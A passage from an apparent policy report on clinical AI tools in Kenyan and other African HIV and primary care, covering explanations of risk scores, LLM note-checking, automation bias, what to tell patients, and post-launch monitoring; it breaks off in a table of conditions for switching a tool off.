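A nurse would rightly find this absurd. The explanation describes the model correctly, but the model has learnt a misleading pattern, because missed appointments partly reflect how long someone has stayed in care.

A plausible factor is more dangerous than an odd one, which at least warns the nurse that something is wrong. If a model was trained on records that list people who switched clinics as lost to follow-up, it may give a patient from a distant village a high score, and "lives far from the clinic" will seem a convincing reason. SHAP values can't show that the outcome labels were wrong, because they only divide the score among the factors.

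Staff can also wrongly assume that changing a factor in the model's explanation will lower a patient's risk by the amount predicted. In the Kenyan data, patients with a six-month supply of tablets had first interruptions at 0.15 times the rate of patients with a one-month supply. Some of that difference is surely because clinics give longer supplies to patients who are already doing well. Salami and colleagues also show how a patient's predicted risk would change if a longer supply were entered into the model. The new prediction reflects the kind of patient who usually gets a longer supply, so giving this patient more tablets may lower her risk by much less.

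Sometimes the reason given for a risk prediction is a gap in the patient's record. Patients with unknown employment status had 1.34 times the rate of interruption of employed patients, so "employment unknown" could appear on a nurse's screen as a reason for concern. A prompt to ask the patient about her job would be more useful. SHAP values also take a lot of computing power, which is a drawback in Kenya, where scoring without them has already slowed clinics' record systems.

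### Written reasons and cited guidelines

An LLM can give its reasons in sentences. AI Consult includes a rationale with every alert, and a good rationale refers to something the clinician can check, such as "the stool test showed no parasites". But an LLM writes its rationale the same way it writes its advice, and it can make up both. The statement about dehydration is an example. A clinician will notice the mistake if she remembers that she didn't check for dehydration, but she may not remember if she has already seen 30 patients that day.

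The reason an LLM gives for a recommendation also may not be what produced it. An LLM can suggest an antibiotic by default and still generate a sensible paragraph about bacterial infection. The clinician should check that explanation against the patient, since it doesn't show how reliable the model is.

Clinicians can look up a cited guideline, but advice can follow the guideline and still be wrong for the patient. In the safety study, the doctors judged that 1,455 of the 1,469 answers fully or mostly followed local guidelines. Only 14 didn't, so at least 101 of the 115 answers with harmful advice were among the 1,455. For example, an LLM might cite the correct dose per kilogram for a child, but the total dose would be too low if a clerk had copied the child's weight from last year's visit.

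A citation can also refer to an old edition, another country's protocol or a passage that doesn't exist. The EMR can reduce these problems by storing the national guidelines and showing the exact paragraph and its date next to the advice. Writing only "according to national guidelines" makes the advice seem more authoritative without giving the clinician anything to check.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

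Experiments disagree on whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong advice. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Adding images that showed the basis for the AI's conclusion did not remove the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

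The best result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment comparing three kinds of advice from GPT-4. One group of radiologists got a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, another got five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and a third got a step-by-step argument. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the advice. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument made the most accurate diagnoses.

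These results may be compatible. A radiologist who reads "the mass has smooth edges, which suggests a benign tumour" can look at the scan and see whether the edges are smooth. The explanation breaks one claim that is hard to judge into several that she can check. An image that highlights part of an X-ray shows where the model found its evidence but contains no argument to check. If this is right, explanations help people who have the evidence and the skill to check each step. A clinical officer can check "the temperature is missing" or "this drug is unsafe in early pregnancy", but she can't easily check a chain of reasoning about a rare disease, and a nurse can't check a SHAP value at all.

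Nobody appears to have repeated the radiology comparison with clinical officers or HIV nurses. Penda has the cases and software to do this, using old notes and deliberate errors. Until someone repeats it, a clinic should treat explanations only as a convenient way to check simple facts.

### Oversight that clinics can afford

A common proposal is to make clinicians write down their own plan before they see any advice. This lets a reviewer see what the advice changed, but it's a weak defence against bad advice. The Nigerian health workers wrote their plans first and still followed a third of the suggestions that would move their plans further from the physician's.

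A pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), had a similar result. Medical experts first estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images and then saw the AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's estimate led them to move their own across a cut-off. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases, but in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments, wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement.

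Telling clinicians how far to trust each piece of advice may work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases, three of which came with deliberately wrong advice. Half the doctors also saw the LLM's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on the average rating of three other LLMs. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The trial can't separate the effects of the two signals, and LLMs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Using three extra models would also add cost and require a good connection.

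The test score is the easier of the two signals to misread. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a radiology experiment in which GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it had radiologists' written descriptions, while the older GPT-4o was right in 27% when it had to interpret the images itself. A score from tidy test cases may be an equally poor guide to how a model handles a hastily written clinic note. Penda would also need a different symbol from its existing traffic light, whose colours show how serious a problem is. A green light that could mean either "no problem found" or "reliable advice" would cause mistakes.

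The tool can also withhold advice when its prediction is uncertain. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduces the overall harm from automation bias but increases missed cases. The screen should therefore state that the tool has no reliable advice on this patient, and the clinician should treat the case as she would without the tool.

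For the most dangerous decisions, it is worth paying for a second person to check. In the safety study, the first note contained a severe or life-threatening risk in 137 of 1,469 visits, or 9%. Penda records over 1,000 visits a day, so if every such visit led to a five-minute call, one doctor would spend nearly eight hours a day on the phone. A network of 16 clinics can afford that, but a single rural clinic would have to share a doctor with others in the district. Clinicians may have used the tool more in difficult cases, so the actual number of calls could be lower.

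The harder part is deciding when to call a second person, because nobody knows in advance which notes are risky. A short list of triggers, such as overriding a red alert about a sick infant or following advice to stop a patient's HIV drugs, would cover much of the danger. The second person should hear about the patient before hearing what the LLM recommended, since otherwise the same wrong advice could mislead both of them.

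Reporting a mistake should take one tap. If the EMR requires a written explanation immediately, busy staff will report almost nothing, as in Kano. A supervisor can ask for details later, and should tell the clinician what happened to the report. Managers shouldn't use the number of reports to estimate how often the tool is wrong. Penda clinicians gave the first version a thumbs up in nearly all their ratings, while the doctors' review found harmful advice in one in 13 answers from the same period.

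All of these measures take time. In the pathology experiment, time pressure didn't make experts accept wrong advice more often, but when they did accept it, their estimates were further from the truth. If a health worker spends 30 seconds checking each of 3.75 recommendations, that takes nearly two minutes of a ten-minute visit. A clinic that can't lengthen its visits should show only the one or two recommendations that matter most. It should also set aside paid time for clinicians to practise on old cases, some with wrong advice planted in them. The errors misled the doctors in Pakistan even after 20 hours of training, so a manager can't assume that trained staff will spot wrong advice. Practice cases would show how many errors each clinician finds.

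## What should patients with limited health literacy be told?

Patients can also catch mistakes, including some that nobody else can, but only if someone explains the alert or record to them in words they understand. When AI Consult misread "FGC" in a note as "female genital circumcision", the patient could have corrected it. A woman who now collects her HIV drugs at another clinic knows that she hasn't stopped treatment, even if her first clinic's EMR lists her as lost to follow-up.

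### Health literacy and safety

*Prevalence of Limited Health Literacy in the Philippines* (Tolabing, Co and colleagues, 2022) defines health literacy as the ability to access, understand, appraise and apply health information, and reports from a national survey that 51.5% of Filipinos had limited health literacy. *Health and eHealth Literacy of Patients With Diabetes in Low-Income Countries* cites a study of 224,751 people in 14 African countries between 2006 and 2015, in which 36% counted as health literate, ranging from under 9% in Niger to 64% in Namibia. *Coping strategies and health literacy among Jordanian patients with myocardial infarction* found limited health literacy in 60% of heart-attack patients in Jordan. The surveys measured health literacy in different ways, so they are a poor basis for ranking countries, and the African data are more than ten years old. Even so, a clinic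 should expect many of its patients to struggle with a written explanation.

Many patients can't read a written message. In *Know Your Audience*, Siedner, Santorino and colleagues (2015) asked 385 patients at an HIV clinic in south-western Uganda to read a sentence in the local language, and 67.5% could read it. Health literacy also includes understanding health information and knowing how to act on it. A patient who reads her appointment card easily may not know what to do if she has to travel the day before the appointment, and someone who can't read may follow a spoken explanation well.

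Patients with limited health literacy can't check the record that the software works from, which is a safety risk. A nurse can help by reading out the few entries that matter most: "I have you down as collecting three months of tablets on 3 March. You're not pregnant, and no medicine has ever given you a rash. Is that right?" This takes about 15 seconds and could catch an unrecorded drug pick-up or pregnancy. It works only if the nurse can correct the entry on the spot or has somewhere to note the correction for the data clerk.

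### What Penda told its patients

Agweyu and colleagues report that patients at Penda never saw AI Consult's screen. What Penda told patients about the tool depended on which study was under way.

Penda Health relied on its general consent form for the quality study in early 2025. The version of its *Patient Data Consent Form* on its website has more than 1,500 words. Staff can read it to patients who can't read it themselves, but that would take about ten minutes, nearly as long as a typical visit. The form doesn't mention AI. It does mention sharing anonymised data with partners to improve "clinical decision support systems", but few patients would connect that phrase with a program checking their clinician's notes.

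Korom and colleagues report that patients had agreed to the general consent form in 77.7% of eligible visits, and they left the other 11,664 visits out of the analysis. The LLM probably still checked the notes of patients who declined, because it ran in shadow mode even for clinicians without access. The ethics committee required no separate consent because the researchers used routine data without names and the study didn't change anyone's care. That is a reasonable argument about the research, but it doesn't settle whether patients should know that an LLM is checking their care.

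Patients in the randomised trial gave written consent before the consultation. Research staff told them that clinicians would have help from a decision-support tool that included AI. Only 11 of 9,702 patients withdrew, but anyone put off by the AI would probably have declined at the start. Patients in the two groups were equally satisfied with their visits, but that doesn't show they were comfortable with AI, because nobody told them whether their own clinician was using it.

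Neither study asked patients what they had understood. Obong'o and colleagues interviewed staff but no patients. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) states that nobody has systematically studied how patients in sub-Saharan Africa understand decisions made by medical AI.

### Four things to explain

A patient may need to know that the clinic uses AI, what the AI flagged or predicted about her, what the clinician decided and how to object. A poster or a sentence at registration can cover the first point. The other three depend on what happened in the visit and on the kind of tool.

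| | An LLM checks the notes | A model predicts treatment interruption |
|---|---|---|
| AI is in use | Tell everyone: "A computer program checks my notes for mistakes" | Tell everyone: "A program suggests whom we should ask about problems with visits" |
| What the AI said | Tell the patient if it changed a plan she had already heard, or if the clinician rejected a serious warning | Tell the patient if she asks, or if the score affects her care |
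| What the clinician decided | Always, with the reason | Always, with the help on offer |
| How to object | Correct the notes or ask for another clinician | Correct the record, or decline the extra help and keep the usual care |

Telling patients about every alert would waste their time, since many alerts are only about gaps in the notes. But if a clinician tells a mother that her son needs metronidazole and then decides against it, the clinician should tell her why: "The test found no parasites, so this medicine wouldn't help him."

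Deciding what to tell patients is harder when the clinician rejects a warning. If the LLM recommends sending a baby to hospital and the clinician disagrees, the mother bears the risk of a mistake. The clinician can say, "The program suggested the hospital. I don't think he needs it, because he is feeding well and breathing normally. If either of those changes, come back immediately." The mother then knows which signs to watch for and can ask for a second opinion. Mentioning the program will worry some parents, so it makes sense to do this only for serious warnings.

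### When to disclose a risk score

Only about 8 in 100 of the Kenyan appointments rated high risk ended in a treatment interruption. A nurse who told each of the patients with these appointments "you are at high risk of stopping your treatment" would mostly be warning people who were going to keep taking their drugs.

The phrase can also sound like an accusation. Kadota, Packel and colleagues (2024), in *Rudi Kundini, Pamoja Kundini (RKPK)*, list stigma and bad experiences at clinics among the reasons people leave HIV care. A woman who has never missed a visit might conclude that the clinic doesn't trust her. If she then avoids the clinic, the warning will have helped cause the interruption. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but there is little reason to risk it, because a nurse can offer help with transport or an early pick-up without mentioning a score.

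Kadota and colleagues' own trial in Tanzania takes this approach. According to the protocol, a model identifies patients at risk of leaving care, and the trial offers half of those who join three counselling sessions and up to three payments of 22,500 shillings (about $10) each for attending. Counsellors and patients helped to design the sessions, which cover practical obstacles and long-term plans and are meant to be respectful. The trial will test the counselling and payments together, so it can't show whether describing the flag differently would matter.

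Staff should disclose the score when they use it to deny the patient something. Suppose a nurse gives a flagged man one month of tablets instead of six so that she can see him more often. He must now make five more trips because of a prediction he has never heard of. He needs to know the reason so that he can correct mistakes, for example by explaining that the "missed" visit in his record was a pick-up at another clinic. He should also get an honest answer if he asks what the computer predicted about him.

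### Numbers, pictures and speech

If a patient wants a number, "8 out of 100 people" is better than "8%". *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review on explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that people consistently find such "natural frequencies" easier to understand than percentages. A picture of 100 figures with some coloured in helps further, even for people who find numbers very difficult. For the Kenyan flag, a nurse could show a card with eight coloured figures and say, "Out of 100 visits like yours, about 8 end with someone going more than four weeks without collecting their tablets. In the other 92, they come back in time." The figure for all patients is about 3 in 100, so "two and a half times the normal risk" would be equally accurate, but it is much more frightening.

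The format can also change how much people trust a test. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with 329 participants, reported that people found natural frequencies easier to understand than likelihood ratios, which compare how common a test result is in people with and without a disease. However, they rated the test as more accurate when they saw likelihood ratios. Patients may likewise trust a number on a clinic's screen too much when they find it hard to understand.

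This evidence is a weak guide to HIV care in Africa. The trial didn't test percentages, and the review *Communicating health risk in chronic kidney disease* found no study of how patients would like to see their own risk. A printed card would also go out of date as interruption rates change.

Stories may work better than numbers for explaining unfamiliar ideas. Ndebele, Wassenaar and colleagues (2012), in *Improving understanding of clinical trial procedures among low literacy populations*, followed up a survey in Malawi in which 61.1% of trial participants had scored below 75% on questions about random allocation, placebos and blinding. The team wrote a story that explained all three with examples from farming, which most Malawians know well. A nurse could explain a risk flag in a similar way: "When the sky is dark, you bring in the maize. It may not rain, but you're ready if it does." Staff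 should first try such comparisons on a few patients, in the language they speak at home, because a comparison that makes sense to a programme officer may confuse or offend patients.

### Teach-back

In teach-back, the patient repeats the advice in her own words and the health worker corrects any misunderstandings. This is better than asking "Do you understand?", because most people will say yes even if they don't. The health worker should say that the purpose is to check how well she explained the advice, so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

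A systematic review, *Teach-back*, found that 95% of studies reported a benefit. This is suspiciously high, and studies with disappointing results may not have been published. Most of the studies tested learning straight after the session, so they don't show what patients remember a month later. In a small randomised trial among people with hepatitis B, *‘Teach-back’ is a simple communication tool that improves disease knowledge*, teach-back improved both knowledge and retention, but these patients already knew a lot about their disease.

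Teach-back is still worth using, because it is cheap and the nurse can tell immediately from the patient's answer whether her explanation worked. Training can be short. In *A stepped wedge cluster randomised trial of nurse-delivered Teach-Back* (Morony, Weir and colleagues, 2018), nurses on an Australian telephone helpline had one two-hour group session and reflected on their own communication after each call. A clinician with ten minutes per patient can't check everything this way, so she should check the one instruction that would be most dangerous to get wrong.

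### From a flag to a conversation

Suppose KenyaEMR marks a woman as "high risk" for treatment interruption. A health worker could take her somewhere private and say the following, stopping after each question:

> "Many people find it hard to get here on the right day, because of work, travel or the cost of transport. Could anything make your next visit difficult? If you'll be away, you can collect your tablets early or pick them up at a clinic near where you're staying. Someone you trust can also collect them for you. Would any of that help? You don't have to choose anything, and you'll get your tablets today either way. We have a computer program that looks at visit records and suggests who we should ask about this. It's often wrong. Our records show you last came on 3 March. Is that right, and have you collected tablets anywhere else since then? I'd like to check that I explained this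 clearly. If you had to travel before your next visit, what would you do about your tablets?"

The script takes little more than a minute to say, not counting the patient's answers. All the help it offers is in the Kenyan ministry's package for high-risk patients. The script doesn't mention a score or a risk level, but if she asks for her score, the health worker can use the "8 out of 100" wording. The question about other clinics could reveal a silent transfer, in which case the flag was wrong and staff can correct the record. The script is an illustration that nobody has tested, so a clinic should try it with a few patients before training staff to use it.

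### Messages on shared phones

Kenya's HIV programme also sends appointment texts to patients at risk of interrupting treatment. According to Nyagah, it plans to put "risk insights" into texts and patient apps so that people can manage their own care. Messages can reach patients between visits, but other people may read them. Of the Ugandan patients in Siedner and colleagues' study, 42.6% shared their phone. In Rana, Haberer and colleagues' *Short Message Service (SMS)-Based Intervention to Improve Treatment Adherence among HIV-Positive Youth* (2015), young people in Kampala felt strongly that texts would work only if their HIV status stayed secret.

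Siedner and colleagues compared three text messages for telling patients about an abnormal blood test. The first was a direct message stating that the result was abnormal, with a request to return as soon as possible. The second had the same words, but the patient had to enter a four-digit PIN to see them. The third was just "ABCDEFG", a code that staff had explained in advance. All three groups could reclaim their transport costs if they came back within seven days.

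| Message | Recognised it, among those who reported receiving a text | Returned within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 34 of 38 (89%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |
| Protected by a PIN | 23 of 38 (61%) | 21 of 49 (43%) |
| Coded | 30 of 35 (86%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |

The PIN protected patients' privacy but seems to have kept many of them from reading the message. The paper concludes that the code worked as well as the direct text, but the groups were too small to support that claim. The code's true return rate could be anywhere from 27 percentage points lower than the direct text's to 13 points higher. The code is still promising for patients who fear that a relative will read their messages. Across all three formats, 65% of the patients who could read a sentence came back in time, compared with 37% of those who couldn't. A phone call would suit patients who can't read a sentence better, provided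 the caller doesn't mention HIV or the clinic's name before confirming who has answered.

The wording of a reminder seems to matter less than whether it arrives. Govathson, Pascoe and colleagues, in *Effect of Behaviourally Informed Text Messages to Promote Retention in HIV Care*, randomised 1,539 South African patients to one of four reminders. About 50% of those sent the standard text came on time, compared with 54% for a text saying that the day was reserved for them, 48% for one saying that most patients come on time, and 51% for one about protecting the people they love. These differences could all be due to chance. The text about a reserved day did better among patients in their first 90 days of treatment, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Many texts never arrived. The paper gives the share as around 60% in one place and nearly 40% in another, and lists changed, shared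 and wrong numbers as reasons. If a number now belongs to someone else, a stranger may get the message.

Text messages can still speed up care. In rural Zimbabwe, *Patient and health-care worker experiences of an HIV viral load intervention* reports that the median wait between a laboratory result and extra counselling fell from 47 to 30 days after results started going out by text. The median was 13 days for patients who came in after getting a text themselves, although people who respond to a text are probably more motivated than most.

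A clinic should ask each patient which phone number is safe to use, what the message may say and when to send it, and check again at later visits. The text can be as plain as "Please remember your appointment on Tuesday". If only flagged patients get reminders, anyone who knows this can work out who has a flag, so it is safer to send everyone the same text and offer flagged patients extra help in private. Patient apps should likewise show the next pick-up date and ways to change it, rather than a risk label. If a husband picks up his wife's phone and sees "high risk of treatment interruption", he learns that she is on treatment and may think she is neglecting it.

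### How much disclosure, and when to ask for consent

Brown and Yamoah argue that clinics should tell every patient when AI makes a decision about her, in plain words and her own language, and that she should be able to ask for a human review. They point out that patients who happen to know about AI are currently better protected than those who don't. They prefer a brief spoken notice to a long form. Their argument applies only to tools that act without a clinician's review, such as software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis where there is no radiologist.

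The case for also telling patients about clinician-reviewed tools is that they can then correct errors and won't feel deceived by finding out later. Some may even be glad to hear that AI is involved. One person interviewed in Gauteng for *The status of machine learning in HIV testing in South Africa* thought young people feel less judged by AI than by an adult health worker.

A one-sentence notice that the clinic uses AI takes only a few seconds. Clinics don't announce every rule in their software, but an LLM deserves a mention because, unlike a date reminder, it can invent a finding. The main argument against a longer explanation is that time and attention are short. A minute on AI may replace a minute on how to take the tablets, and it could make a patient doubt good advice, or trust bad advice because a computer gave the same advice.

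Specific consent, where the patient agrees to the AI separately from her care, is harder to justify for every visit. The Malawian survey shows that people may understand little of what they have agreed to, and another signature from someone who can't read the form protects the clinic more than the patient. A patient who refuses also loses a check that sometimes catches real mistakes. If people who distrust the clinic refuse more often, developers will have less data on the patients most likely to leave care.

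A sensible compromise is to tell all patients about the software and let them opt out, whatever the law requires. Opting out has to stop the software from processing the patient's notes, not just hide the alerts. Clinics should ask for specific consent before they use identifiable records for research, send risk information to a phone or let software act before anyone has reviewed its output. An automatic text to a flagged patient may reveal her risk and go out before anyone has reviewed it, so staff should get her permission when they ask which number is safe.

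## How can a tool be monitored after launch?

A clinic that tells patients a program checks their notes needs to know that the program still works. Tests before launch cover only the patients, drugs and forms the clinic had at the time. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) calls for statistically sound checks of predictive models after launch, because the models can get worse as patients, clinical practice, equipment and data collection change, a problem researchers call drift. Clinics that rely on donors and a foreign LLM supplier have further reasons to keep checking.

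### What can change

The length of a drug supply is an easily overlooked example. For *The perceived impacts of United States foreign development assistance reductions*, Tantum, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 workers at 34 government health facilities in Zambia in April and May 2025. One hospital nurse said that some patients were getting three months of HIV drugs instead of six because of an expected shortage. A model trained on records like Kenya's, where shorter supplies are associated with more treatment interruptions, would probably raise these patients' risk scores. Part of the increase would be justified, because more trips mean more chances to miss one, but a patient who gets fewer tablets because of a shortage isn't necessarily doing any worse.

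The outcome can become more or less common. Kenya's monthly interruption rate nearly tripled between July 2024 and January 2025. Predicted risks that were right on average in July would have averaged just over a third of the actual rate by January, even if the model still ranked patients correctly.

An LLM's advice can become outdated when guidelines change. Penda's prompt contains a summary of the guidelines, so if the health ministry replaces a malaria drug, the LLM may keep recommending the old one until somebody edits the prompt. The supplier owns the model and can change it too. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial's results are tied to a specific model version. They enrolled their first patients on 22 April 2025 but name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, so either the model changed during the trial or the label is imprecise. A clinic should log the model and prompt versions with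 every answer so that staff can later tell which combination produced a bad one.

Forms and data feeds also change. In Penda's quality study, the structured field for the patient's main complaint was missing from the data after 9 April 2025, so Korom and colleagues had to leave the last nine days out of their analysis of history-taking. The researchers noticed because they needed the field, but a model may produce an answer without it.

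### When the money stops

The US aid freeze of January 2025 affected the software and the people who maintained it at the same time. PEPFAR Watch's *Deadly Pause* (2025) reports a survey of PEPFAR-supported organisations conducted in the last four days of that month. Two-thirds of respondents said their organisations had already dismissed staff. One said PEPFAR paid for their organisation's whole IT department, which handled the EMR. According to WashU Public Health (2026), PEPFAR had been paying more than 346,000 front-line health workers in 55 countries.

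The clearest account of conditions inside clinics after the aid cuts comes from Zambia, where several workers told Tantum and colleagues that their facility had lost an internet connection funded by USAID, the US aid agency, and that records had become harder to use. A clerk at a small rural hospital said its Starlink connection had stopped working. Urban facilities lost HIV clinic staff and contact tracers. The researchers didn't check whether the aid cuts had caused each problem.

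The evidence from Kenya is harder to interpret. Nation.Africa's *How US funding freeze derails Kenya's tracking of disease outbreaks* describes a government assessment that warned of breakdowns, fewer upgrades and cyberattacks on KenyaEMR, and of more reporting errors as donor-funded training ended. These were risks rather than recorded failures. On 4 April the health ministry said that patient data were secure and unaffected by the aid suspension, but The Star reports that HIV officials still lacked full access to USAID-supported systems. UNAIDS's *Impact of US funding cuts on HIV programmes in Kenya* (2025), published the same day, cites media reports that national summary data were inaccessible. Both accounts could be true, since data can be secure but inaccessible.

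In May 2025 Kenya's health minister announced a plan to move KenyaEMR and other systems from US to Kenyan servers, according to allAfrica's *Kenya to Repatriate Health Data After Trump-Era USAID Cuts*. The Standard's *Cloud push to keep patient data local reaches thousands of health facilities* later reported, relying largely on the supplier, Palladium, that local hosting now supports the national data warehouse. Local servers reduce dependence on foreign hosting, but maintaining the model still requires paid staff.

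A programme should decide before launch who will pay for monitoring if the donor leaves. Tantum and colleagues suggest that Zambia's government protect domestic money for essential staff whom donors used to fund, including data staff. If a programme can't commit to paying even one such salary, it should choose a tool that does little harm if no one monitors it, such as a list of patients who are overdue for a visit.

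### Ordinary software faults

Tools also fail because of simple configuration errors. In the Kenyan trial, a temporary error in the EMR's configuration gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues counted 45 protocol violations, or 0.4% of recruited visits, before the team corrected the error. In an ordinary clinic, an error that removes some clinicians' access to the tool could last longer, because they can easily mistake a missing alert for a sign that the visit had no problems.

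The fault that always put the unassisted plan first in the Nigerian study began on 30 January 2025 and lasted almost four weeks. Abaluck and colleagues had corrected it by 25 February, but it left them with usable physicians' ratings from only 491 of 660 visits. Counting how often each plan came first would have revealed the fault much sooner. If the order is random, the unassisted plan comes first ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 tries.

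According to Korom and colleagues, Penda's managers can use a database to look up the inputs, colours and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day, but staff discovered that the tool was responding slowly only by watching clinicians at work. An automatic record of response times could have revealed the delay earlier. It would not show whether a clinician writes her notes after the patient has left, so someone should still watch a few visits at each clinic every few months.

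### When a model looks worse because it helped

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 80 would interrupt treatment without follow-up. Staff follow up all 1,000 and prevent half of the interruptions. Staff then record only 40 interruptions, so the model's positive predictive value seems to have fallen from 8% to 4%. A manager who looks only at that figure might drop the model, even though the figure fell because follow-up prevented interruptions.

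Retraining on these records makes the problem worse, because the new model will estimate such patients' risk at 4%. If the programme flags only patients above 5%, it will stop flagging this group, their follow-up will stop, and 80 of the next 1,000 will interrupt treatment. The records will then show an 8% risk again, and the cycle can repeat.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) gives a British example. Doctors prescribe statins to people with a high predicted risk of heart disease, and a model retrained on the results would underestimate the risk of similar people. This effect, in which a prediction leads to actions that change the outcome, is called performative prediction.

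The size of the error depends on how many interruptions the follow-up prevents. If staff reach only a third of flagged patients, as in the western Kenyan pilot, and prevent half of the interruptions among them, the records will show 67 interruptions instead of 80. A weak programme can therefore retrain its model with little distortion, but the distortion grows as follow-up prevents more interruptions.

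*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that a prediction can also cause the outcome it forecasts. Suppose a model flags patients who are likely to miss a visit, and a nurse gives them one month of tablets instead of six. If the extra trips lead some of them to miss a visit, the model will look more accurate because of missed visits that its flags helped cause.

Kenya needs to settle this soon, because Nyagah lists continuous retraining on the outcomes of interventions among the programme's future opportunities.

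### Three remedies

The cheapest remedy is to record who received help, what kind and when, which programmes need to know anyway. These records don't solve the problem by themselves. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) warns against retraining the model only on flagged patients whom nobody helped, because staff don't choose whom to help at random. Suppose staff help the 500 patients who worry them most, and that group includes 60 of the 80 patients likely to interrupt treatment. Only 20 of the 500 unhelped patients then interrupt treatment, which again suggests a risk of 4%.

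Statisticians can try to correct for this by comparing patients who were helped with similar patients who were not, and estimating what would have happened without the help. This works only if the EMR records everything that influenced both who was helped and what happened to them, including a nurse's impression that a patient was unhappy. Chislett and colleagues, writing mainly about Britain, think no part of the health system has data this complete. Clinics that type up paper forms days later have even less complete data.

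The most reliable remedy is a hold-out group, a small random set of patients whose scores staff don't see. These patients can still get any help the clinic offers if a nurse thinks they need it. Their outcomes show the risk under usual care, so developers can safely retrain the model on this group's data. Comparing the group's outcomes with everyone else's also shows whether the scores help patients.

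The obvious objection is that the clinic withholds a useful score from patients who haven't agreed to go without it. Asking for consent would help, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, which biases the data. Chislett and colleagues also note that a patient who knew a score was available would expect her doctor to use it. But if nobody can update the model safely, its predictions eventually get worse for every patient.

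Their answer depends on how quickly a missing score could hurt someone. They think a hold-out group could be justified for a Scottish model that predicts emergency hospital admissions over the next year. They reject one for an American model that estimates hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Treatment interruption is usually closer to the Scottish case, since staff can still call a patient who misses a visit. Pregnant women and people with advanced disease face more immediate danger, so a programme should leave them out of the hold-out group. It will then have no data unaffected by the tool for updating these patients' predictions.

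The harm to patients who go without follow-up can be estimated. Kenya's model rated about 280,000 appointments as high risk in one quarter. If 8% of them would end in an interruption without follow-up, a 1% hold-out group would contain 2,800 appointments and about 224 interruptions, which is enough to measure the risk well. If follow-up prevents half of interruptions, withholding it from this group would lead to about 112 more, while follow-up would prevent about 11,100 among the other 99%. One clinic can't do this alone, because 1% of its flagged patients might be ten people.

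No trial has yet shown that acting on these scores keeps HIV patients in care, which also weakens the objection. And many programmes can't follow up everyone they flag. If staff usually run out of time partway down the risk-ranked list, they can draw lots among patients near that point to decide whom to follow up. This gives a fair comparison without reducing the number of people followed up, though it measures the effect only for patients at about that level of risk.

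A programme can also first check whether it has a feedback problem, meaning that its predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a method that gives a yes-or-no answer from an experiment on a limited number of cases, which a programme could repeat at intervals. If the answer is no, the programme can retrain on ordinary records without this problem, but it should question whether the flags are worth paying for.

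### Monitoring without data scientists

Stanford Medicine in California shows what a rich hospital can do. Its system, ChatEHR, gives LLMs access to a patient's whole record, either for fixed tasks such as finding patients who may need hospice care or for open questions from clinicians. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, describe how the hospital monitors it. A small programme can copy most of the ideas in a cheaper form:

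| Question | Small programme | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool running? | Monthly count of visits, alerts and responses at each clinic | Automatic logs of response times, errors and use |
| Is it right? | A clinician reviews 50 random visits a month | Error estimates for summaries from a 10% sample of sessions; clinicians' feedback on fixed tasks |
| Has something changed? | Rerun 100 old notes after any change to the model, prompt or forms | Rerun test cases when a model changes; extract old records again to detect changes in the data |
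| Does anyone act on it? | Count the flagged patients who received help | Track the share of flagged patients who get the recommended follow-up |

Counting red alerts each month takes only a spreadsheet. At a clinic with 1,000 visits a month and red alerts in 40% of them, the rate can differ by about four percentage points between two months by chance. A bigger change needs an explanation. Fewer red alerts may mean that clinicians are making fewer mistakes, or that a new model version is missing more of them.

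Rerunning old notes can distinguish between these explanations. If the same notes get the same colours as before, the clinicians or their patients have changed. An LLM's answers vary a little, so the programme should run the set twice at the start to see how many colours change when nothing else has. At the Kenyan trial's cost of 4 US cents per patient, running 100 notes once would cost about $4.

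The reviewer should choose visits at random and include those that ended with no alert, because those visits contain the errors the tool missed. Reviewing 50 visits at five minutes each takes about four hours. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, as in the safety study of AI Consult's first version, a sample of 50 would contain no harmful answers only about 2% of the time. Complaints and ratings can't replace this review. Shah and colleagues report that only about 5% of users give feedback, while they found an average of 2.3 unsupported statements per summary in their own sample.

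Each clinic needs its own figures, because a network average would hide a clinic where the tool had stopped working or clinicians had stopped using it. Agweyu and colleagues' safety study found that clinicians used AI Consult in 80.6% of visits at Kangemi in September 2024, compared with 40.7% at Umoja 2. Small clinics can combine three months of data to reduce the effect of chance.

### When to switch the tool off

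The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board, which reviewed the data early, after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend suspending the trial. An ordinary clinic has no such board. It needs written conditions and a named person who can switch the tool off without asking the supplier. The thresholds below are only a starting point:

| What happens | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| The tool's advice may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Turns off that kind of alert the same day, until a physician has reviewed the case |
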